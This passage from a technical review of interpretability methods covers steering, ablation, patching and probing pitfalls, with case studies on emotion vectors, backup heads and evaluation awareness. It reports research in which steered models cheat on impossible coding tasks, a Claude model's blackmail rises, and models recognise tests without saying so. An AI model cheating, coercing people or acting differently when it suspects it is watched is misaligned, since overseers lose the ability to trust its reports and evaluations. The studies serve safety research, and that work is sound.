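Another of Peiris's examples is less convincing. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this would be anomalous if the vectors represented emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe to be correct.

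A battery could separate the two explanations by varying the situation and the emotion independently. One story might describe a person with few options who feels calm, and another a person with many options who feels desperate. If the "desperate" vector tracks the feeling in such stories, and steering with it makes risky choices more likely even when good options remain, the situational explanation becomes harder to defend.

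Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors influence outputs but describe them as representations of emotional concepts, not functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for some time. They want to see comparable changes in how a model processes information. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

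### Stricter controls for valence

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested a single direction from negative to positive states, with more controls. Their model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, describes each six times, and then chooses one to continue in.

In the cleanest version, the model writes every description without steering. The researchers run the finished text through the model again and add the valence direction only at the passages about one zone. They switch steering off before the choice. The visible text is identical in every condition, so any effect must pass through the KV cache, the data that a model stores about earlier tokens. If $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones, the readout is

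$$\Delta m=\left[\ln\frac{p_S}{p_U}\right]_{\text{steered}}-\left[\ln\frac{p_S}{p_U}\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

In OLMo-2-32B, an open model, this rose steadily as the dose went from negative to positive. Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect.

Several controls make it unlikely that steering produced the effect just by disturbing the model. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in OLMo-2-32B. Because a random direction may not correspond to any concept in the model, Berg and Kaiser also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These also had smaller effects than the valence direction in the five models. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect, which rules out a tendency to name the steered zone whatever the question.

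The battery also included a test that steering should not affect, in which the models repeated an earlier description word for word. Accuracy stayed high in most models, so steering had not simply disrupted their recall of the text. Accuracy did fall at high doses in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B.

In another test, the text said that someone called Maya had visited the zones. Steering those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as when the text said the model had visited them. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The direction therefore seems to make the zone itself more or less attractive to anyone, rather than changing the model's memory of which zone felt better to it.

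In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed the steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns at the full negative dose and 21% at half that dose, compared with 4% to 5% at positive doses and about 7% for random directions. Berg and Kaiser say none of this establishes that a model experiences anything.

Their results show that valence can influence choices without a more specific emotion. Valence is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the preference results in Claude, though it does not explain why subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail.

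### Claims of having a mind

A battery can also test whether two functions are separable. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether training models not to claim consciousness also weakens their theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. They took three safety-trained models and removed the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and normally leads to refusals.

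The models then rated their own agency, consciousness, sentience, personhood and soul 1.2 to 2.9 points higher. The changes on three theory-of-mind benchmarks were not statistically significant. The intervals here are approximate and follow from the p-values:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 | 0.485 | −4.3 to 9.1 |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 | 0.063 | −8.6 to 0.2 |
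| SimpleToM | +0.8 | 0.752 | −3.9 to 5.4 |

Removing the direction affects claims of having a mind much more reliably than it affects theory of mind. But the results don't show that theory of mind is unaffected, because the data are compatible with a fall of 8 points on HI-ToM. To support a claim of no effect, a researcher should decide in advance the largest change that would count as negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that limit.

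This is also a single dissociation, because no intervention in the study harmed theory of mind while leaving the self-ratings unchanged. Ratings may be easier to shift than accuracy. For a second kind of evidence, Kim and colleagues compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. The directions for safety and for attributing minds became more opposed (cosine similarity fell by 0.167), while the similarity between safety and theory of mind hardly changed (+0.001).

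The other tests in the battery show that the effect extended beyond claims about the self. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models also attributed more of a mind to robots (+2.1), natural things such as the ocean (+2.3) and animals (+1.6). They also expressed a stronger belief in God. If Kim and colleagues had tested only self-ratings and theory of mind, the removed direction would have looked much more specialised than it is.

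### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a perfect double dissociation can suggest the wrong function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to an accurate simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

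Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher could easily conclude from this that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. One game may need a particular operation to start while another does not. The double dissociation correctly shows that the games depend on partly different transistors, but it is a mistake to infer that a transistor's function is to run the game that fails without it.

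The same mistake is possible with head A in the invented table. Ablating it worsens performance on the noun-or-verb test, but the head might instead identify short words or the word before the verb, if the noun-or-verb test relies on these more than the plural test does.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single operation, for example by having the chip repeat the same calculation at every step. A researcher studying a language model can also predict failures on tests that look quite different. If head A tracks parts of speech, ablating it should make the model confuse the French words for "book" as a noun (*livre*) and as a verb (*réserver*), but should not harm other translations that depend equally on short words. A "Donkey Kong transistor" would fail such a test, because its effects would not follow the game's theme.

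### Too few controls, too many comparisons

With only a few control tests, a component can look specific by luck. Suppose ablating it harms 20% of the model's abilities. If the battery has three control tests, each of a randomly chosen ability, there is a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) that the ablation harms none of the three abilities tested. With 20 control tests, the chance that it harms none is about 1%.

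In a large battery, some results will look significant by chance. Kim and colleagues broke down one benchmark by how many layers of belief a question involves, from two ("Anna thinks that Ben wants...") to six. Only the questions with six layers showed a significant difference. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, so the six-layer result needs a new test before anyone interprets it.

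Searching for components produces more false positives. The largest model in Li and Subramani's study has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 59 false positives even if no component affected the behaviour. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, or select components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

A simple check is to compare a direction with many random ones. When Berg and Kaiser combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. If valence were no different from the random directions, it would have a 1 in 25 (4%) chance of ranking first in any one model.

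### When the judge is wrong

Many behaviours in a battery require a judgement, such as whether a reply is cheating, and researchers often give that job to another language model. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If those shares stay constant,

$$\text{measured change}=(s-f)\times\text{true change}$$

A judge that detects 80% of real cases ($s=0.8$) and wrongly flags 10% of the rest ($f=0.1$) would report a real increase of 50 percentage points as 35. The larger danger is that steering changes the judge's error rate. If agitated wording in the steered outputs raises $f$ from 0.1 to 0.2, a behaviour that never occurs will seem to rise by 10 points.

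*Emotion steering moves cheat* had two Claude models judge the same replies. Their agreement about cheating, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both judges flag half the replies, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree on 72% of replies.

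The two judges disagreed enough to change the conclusions. After researchers suppressed a direction that predicted cheating, one judge reported a rise from 53% to 57% in one condition, while the other reported a fall from 57% to 27%. They disagreed even more about whether the model was fixated on its goal. In another condition, one reported a fall from 93% to 0%, while the other reported 100% before and after. A researcher who used only the judge that reported the fall to 0% would have reported a large effect.

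Average scores can also rise without any serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes suppressing the model's internal directions for recognising tests. Deception scores rose slightly, but the increase came from marginal changes in ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Reading a sample of the transcripts helps to detect such cases.

### When the model is simply damaged

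Steering a model in opposite directions with the same strength may damage its output by different amounts. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters always rated text steered towards joy as positive and text steered towards anger as negative. But the joyful text scored an average of 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, and the angry text scored 2.43. If the model steered towards anger then did worse on a planning test, its loss of coherence would be a more likely cause than anger.

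A researcher can lower the dose of the direction that harms coherence more until replies are equally coherent under both directions, and check as before that the replies are well formed. Comparing against a random direction of the same length is a weaker safeguard here, because a direction that the model normally uses may be much more disruptive.

### When adding and removing have the same effect

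If a feature causes a behaviour, adding more of it and ablating it should usually have opposite effects. *Emotion steering moves cheat* found a case where they did not. It gave Gemma-2-2B an impossible programming task, a history of seven failures and a way to cheat. Ablating one learned feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, but so did adding more of it. A researcher who ran only the ablation could have confidently concluded that the feature suppresses cheating, and one who only added more of it could have concluded the opposite.

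The study's explanation is that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation. Alternatively, the model may need a normal level of the feature to refuse. Under either explanation, the feature does not simply turn cheating on or off.

Testing equal doses of both signs separates the two kinds of effect. If $E(d)$ is the change in behaviour at dose $d$, then

$$E_{\text{signed}}=\frac{E(d)-E(-d)}{2},\qquad E_{\text{shared}}=\frac{E(d)+E(-d)}{2}$$

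The signed part depends on the direction of steering, and the shared part is the same whichever way the researcher steers. The study's steering results, with "calm" and "confident" combined, show both patterns:

| Way to cheat | No steering | Dose +0.15 | Dose −0.15 | Signed part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely mark the solution as verified | 26% | 44% | 4% | +20 | −2 |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 8% | 0% | +4 | −42 |

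In the first scenario, steering towards calm and confidence increases cheating and steering away reduces it. In the second, steering in either direction reduces it sharply. A researcher who only steered away would conclude from both scenarios that the model needs calm and confidence to cheat, but in the second, almost any steering along this axis might reduce cheating.

An effect that is the same at both signs doesn't always mean damage. Berg and Kaiser found that some of their control directions, such as those for size or speed, moved the choice the same way at both signs. They interpret this as a general preference against the steered zone, so their evidence for valence is how the choice changes with the sign.

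## When is the intervention itself at fault?

Flip rates, KL divergence, probes and behavioural tests all compare a model before and after an intervention. If the intervention removes less than the researcher intended, or breaks something else, they will all be misleading. Agreement between several readouts doesn't protect against this, because they all depend on the same faulty intervention.

### Removing an important component can change nothing

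Suppose components A and B each send a signal of 1 to a later neuron, which adds $4\min(1,A+B)$ to the logit of the right answer. The only other answer has a logit of 0.

| Removed | Signal reaching the neuron | Logit of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| A | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Testing one component at a time gives a flip rate and a KL divergence of zero for both, so A and B look irrelevant. Only their joint removal shows that the answer depends on them. If $E$ is the effect on the logit, the interaction is

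$$E_{AB}-E_A-E_B=-4-0-0=-4$$

Patching the same network can give the opposite impression, because restoring A alone on a corrupted prompt that lacks both signals brings back all 4 logits. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes more generally, from an idealised model, that a component can be important even if ablating it has no effect, and that a successful patch doesn't show the component is necessary.

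Real models also compensate for missing components. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared each layer's total effect, measured by ablating it, with its direct effect, which is what the layer adds directly to the top token's logit while all later layers keep their original values. Ablation should usually have the larger effect because it also disrupts later layers that use the missing output, but for most prompts and layers its effect was smaller.

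Ablating an attention layer can understate its contribution because later layers compensate. *The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports two ways this happens. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the logit of the top token, also pushed it down less when the attention layer that promoted it was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an attention layer that directly contributes 3 logits would appear to contribute only 0.9.

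The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause this.

### Finding the backups

Compensation is well documented in the John and Mary task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three "name mover" heads from GPT-2 small. The gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

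Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations, and larger sets would take far more. Gong and colleagues instead start with a set $S$ that the researcher already suspects. They ablate each other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ removed, and measure how much its effect grows:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u)$$

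Here $\delta z$ is the change in the logits, and $\mathcal E$ is its variance across tokens, weighted by the unaltered model's probabilities. For small changes to the intact model, $\mathcal E$ is about twice the KL divergence. Researchers can therefore compute the score without a right answer and use it for a function with no output, if they have another way to choose $S$.

A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time on this score, compared with 60.3% when the researchers ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. To check whether other severe damage would produce the same ranking, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the 94.1% figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance. In another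 test, they removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. The gap between the names then fell sharply, which is direct evidence that these heads compensate for the loss of the name movers.

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler mechanism, in which the later component always responds to the earlier one in the same way. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and $-1$ is the value for the opposite version. For most later components,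 the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If a component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat until the signal drops below some level. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's contributions at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, and the lines predicted the contributions at $\pm\tfrac12$ to within a median of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. In GPT-2 small's John and Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

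A component can also look dormant when its contribution varies linearly with the dose of the core signal. If $\mathrm{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-2$, the component contributes nothing at the normal dose and 2 logits when the core signal is at its neutral value. A single ablation in the intact model would miss it, but its contribution grows steadily as the dose falls, with no point at which it switches on.

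A model may respond to the removal of a component through more than one mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so that response must depend on other routes through the network.

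### Losing information or adding damage

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two reasons why replacing an activation may harm a model. The first is deletion, which removes information that the activation carried about the input. The second is spoofing, which inserts false or inconsistent information. The replacement may make the model treat one input as if it were another, or give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training.

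Suppose a component's activation is 11 for nouns and 9 for verbs, equally often, and later layers add its distance from 10 to a logit. The component therefore moves the logit by $+1$ or $-1$. Replacing the activation has these effects:

| Replacement | New contribution to the logit | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10) | 0 | 1 |
| Value from a random input (9 or 11) | −1 or +1 | 2 |
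| Zero | −10 | 101 |

All three replacements remove the information about the word's part of speech, but replacing with zero also adds a very large disturbance. The squared change matters because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small logit shift.

The dose formula of Ahmad and colleagues shows the problem in another way. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two natural values and $\Delta$ is the opposite value minus the current one, a replacement $v$ has the dose

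$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

For a noun in the example, $\Delta=-2$, so zero corresponds to a dose of $-10$, or ten times the signal for a verb. For a verb, $\Delta=2$ and the dose is $+10$, which exaggerates the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

The mean isn't always safe either. In the example it is 10, a value that the component never takes, and more complicated later layers might respond to it strangely. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm:

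$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(M(x;\,C=a),\,M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;C=a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them. The method compares the model with itself, so it doesn't need an answer key. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant $a$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average of their losses cannot be lower than the smallest one.

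Li and Janson compared ablation methods across the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling from another input. If replacing a component's output with the best constant, as optimal ablation does, removes as much information as the other methods, then the rest of each method's effect comes from spoofing. For zero ablation, the rest is 88.9% of the effect.

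Another common method replaces a component's activation with one from a closely matched prompt, in this case one with different names. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to this method, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Matched prompts work well for swapping names, but they are much harder to write for a function such as recognising a test, because changing whether a prompt looks like a test may mean changing most of its text.

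Optimal ablation can also miss a function if the test set is too narrow. If every sentence uses "book" as a verb, the best constant will probably encode "verb". Fixing the component at that constant then doesn't hurt the model's performance, however much the model uses the component. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the average comes from those sentences. The prompts used to choose the constant should therefore include different values of the property.

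Reporting results for several replacement values is useful. If an effect appears with zero but nearly disappears with the mean and the optimal constant, it probably reflects an unnatural input to later layers. An effect that persists with all of them is better evidence that the missing information matters.

### A patch can open an unused pathway

Patching can create unnatural activations even though the inserted value comes from a real run. Researchers often patch only one direction of an activation and leave the rest alone, and the combination may never occur naturally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

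For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patch works if the two prompts' activations differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ changes the output. These properties can come from two unrelated directions. The activations may differ along a disconnected direction, which has no effect on the output, but match along a normally dormant direction, which can change it. If $v$ mixes the two, the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation along the dormant one.

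Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $h=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. Only the third unit passes $x$ to the output, since the first is disconnected and the second is always zero.

If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Patching the third unit would produce the same output, but here the third unit still holds 1. The extra 4 comes entirely from the second unit, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

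They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the John and Mary task, the model records whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, the method that trains a mapping on the model's outputs, to find a direction for this in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed:

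| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the rest of the model cannot use, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model give the right answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. A successful patch in the MLP block is therefore poor evidence that the block learned to record the order of the names.

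### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion and show that the test can also reject the correct direction. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, $(0,0,1)$, has a disconnected part, because the second and third units can vary together without changing the output. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

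That result depends on the vector's length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and both directions reduce to the same vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. The test therefore cannot identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the block's output has 768 dimensions and different directions can stay distinct.

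Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that patching can remove a large percentage of the logit difference while barely changing the model's probabilities. This is possible when the original difference is small, but here it averaged about 3.5 logits, so the 46.7% removed is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that three such components together would reliably change the answer.

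The objection to a second experiment, about factual recall, is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training could simply have found a direction that forces one answer. The name experiment doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

The main disagreement is about what the MLP direction represents. The MLP could contain two real name-order signals that normally cancel each other, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this fits their data but think it unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. Wu and colleagues consider such hidden structure a real property of the network.

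Both groups nevertheless conclude that the MLP block normally contributes little to this task. Researchers can therefore check a result by comparing a patch to one direction with a patch to the whole component. If only the patch to the direction has an effect, they need separate evidence that the model uses that direction in ordinary runs.

### When the code ablates something else

An intervention can also fail because the software changes the wrong numbers. Huang found such an error in existing code for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer computes a separate output for each head, joins these outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a slice of the final output to zero, as if each slice still belonged to one head.

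For example, suppose two heads produce $a=3$ and $b=1$, and the matrix mixes them into $(a+b,\,a-b)=(4,2)$. Ablating the first head before the mixing sets $a$ to zero and gives $(1,-1)$. Zeroing the first output after the mixing gives $(0,2)$, where the remaining entry, $a-b$, still depends on both heads.

Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057 on the word-copying task, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. Both versions produce plausible drops in performance, so a readout is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Huang tested the code directly, checking that it changed only the intended head's values before the mixing and that switching the ablation off restored the original output exactly.

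Even a correctly implemented intervention can seem to have no effect if the metric can't detect it. On the arithmetic test, accuracy was already at its floor, so it couldn't show any further damage. But ablating the five heads selected for copying, one at a time, lowered the log-probability of the right answers by about 0.27 nats on average, which showed that these heads affected arithmetic too.

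The choice of random heads also matters, because a disturbance in the first layers can affect almost everything that follows. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, so Huang drew 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the selected heads, in addition to random sets from the whole model. The layer-matched sets had an average effect on copying of 0.051 nats, compared with 0.412 for the selected heads, and none had an effect as large as that of the selected heads.

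Huang had chosen the heads on one half of the examples and measured these effects on the other half.

These controls show that the heads matter more than similar ones, but not that they are specific to copying. Their weak advantage on copying over arithmetic was 0.139 nats ($p=0.078$ against random heads) and fell to 0.056 nats in the larger rerun ($p=0.274$).

### The same head can have a different role in another task

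Even a well-implemented ablation measures a component's role only in the contexts the researcher tests. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same facts with different instructions. Each prompt included which connections existed between points A, B and C. In one instruction, they asked whether there was a path from A to C through B, and in another, they asked whether A connected directly to C.

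They distinguish a component's importance from its influence. Importance is how far the right answer's lead falls when they replace the component's activation with its mean. Influence is how strongly a small change in one component affects a later one. If $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the later component's values after pushes of $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ on component $i$, the influence is

$$I_{ij}=\frac{z_j^+-z_j^-}{2\delta}$$

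With the same facts in the prompt, changing the instruction from the path question to the direct one more than doubled one head's influence on a later head in Falcon-H1-1.5B, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. It also reduced the earlier head's influence on the late residual stream, from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

Mohapatra and Bassett report that in all four models where they compared the two, the overall pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance. This comparison is weak because the late residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance pattern's squared length, so that pattern had little room to change. When they considered only the three attention heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

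A second experiment gives clearer evidence that roles change. The prompts asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to report either the first or the second of several facts. The researchers kept the written instruction the same but edited an early layer's activations, adding the average difference in activations between the two instructions. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits of the same kind did not change the answers.

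When the task changed, the share of two later heads' response in Gemma that depended on the second fact rose by 78.9 and 97.1 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the first instruction might have concluded that these heads detect the first fact, although they respond to whichever fact the task requires.

In Gemma, restoring either head to its original output reversed only about 1% to 2% of the change in the answer's margin. A head can therefore be an excellent indicator of what the model is doing and still have little effect by itself. Repeating an intervention under several instructions, while keeping the facts the same, helps separate a head's general role from its role in one task.

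### A rejected direction as a negative control

Intervening on random directions, as in amnesic probing, tests whether any disturbance of the same kind would have the same effect. Another control is a direction that came from the same fitting procedure but failed its validation test. Unlike a random direction, it will share many of the procedure's unintended features, such as a tendency to pick up the wording of the prompts.

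Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used this control in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* to study models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The models answered factual questions and then received a reply such as "Are you certain about that?" For each model, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between cases where it gave in and cases where it kept its answer to the same question. They decided in advance that a direction would pass only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and above a threshold from shuffled labels.

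They then ablated directions from three models and measured how often each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Validation | Change in switching rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Barely passed | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

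Ablation reduced Qwen2.5-7B's switching rate by about a quarter. It had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Aamir and Bin Adil take as evidence that ablation does not reduce switching just by disturbing a model.

This control doesn't show that the validated direction had a larger effect than the rejected one. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with an approximate 95% interval of −2.6 to 8.0, where positive values mean the validated direction had the larger effect. The control also came from a smaller model, which may respond differently to any ablation. Testing several rejected or random directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself would be more convincing, especially if its activations varied as much along them as along the validated direction.

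The study also shows why the unablated runs must use the same software as the ablated ones. In the program that allowed ablation, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, even without the ablation. In the ordinary program, with the same weights, the rate was below 1%. Comparing ablated runs from the first program with unablated runs from the second would have made the ablation appear to cause the loops.

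## Do the measures agree on evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers have studied it with probes, ablation, steering and behavioural tests, sometimes in the same models, so it is useful for comparing the measures. The results often conflict. A probe can separate test prompts from ordinary ones without predicting which replies will mention a test. An intervention that stops a model from mentioning tests can also change its refusals through a different mechanism.

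### Counting remarks and asking questions

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and sometimes remark there that a prompt looks like a test. Such remarks are stated awareness, and developers usually have another model count them. The count can fall because a model recognises fewer tests, or because it mentions fewer of the tests it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an example from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

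Asking a model whether it is being tested has a different weakness, because the question itself may suggest a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models that they were talking to real users and then asked whether they were in an evaluation. The models still said yes 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the technical style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary users' writing.

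We also can't reliably tell from a prompt's source whether the model thinks it is being tested. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and a real user may type something that looks like a test.

### A probe that does not predict the remarks

The six open models that Heidari and colleagues studied rarely mentioned tests, but a direction in the models' activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. The direction came from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". A judge scored 3,000 replies per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts strategically to the test).

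The probe's scores and the judge's hardly agreed on individual prompts. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

The rarity of the remarks is part of the reason. If a share $p$ of replies have the same non-zero score and the rest score 0, the rank correlation cannot exceed

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

In Nemotron3-49B, only 0.17% of replies had a non-zero score, so even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.07. In Qwen3-32B, 5.27% did, and the limit is about 0.39. The probe's correlation of 0.188 in Qwen3-32B is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74 for picking out the replies with a non-zero score. But the best random direction reached 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67, and in four of the six models random directions did better than the probe. The comparison with random directions is therefore stronger evidence against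 the probe than the low correlation is.

Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the same direction, and this did change what the models said. Steering towards "evaluator" raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and many settings produced empty replies. Steering the other way could not lower the score much because it was already close to zero.

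These findings are compatible, because steering shows only that a strong signal along the direction is enough to make some models talk about tests. The natural signal may be too weak to do so, and the model may not use it for anything else. Steering along a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might also just bring up the subject of evaluation.

### Six scores for 37 models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the measures agree across models instead of across prompts. If evaluation awareness were a single ability, a model that scored highly on one measure would tend to score highly on the others. They collected six scores for up to 37 open models, including how well each model sorts transcripts into tests and real use, how well a probe can distinguish the two from the model's activations, and how much the framing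 of a harmful request changes the model's behaviour.

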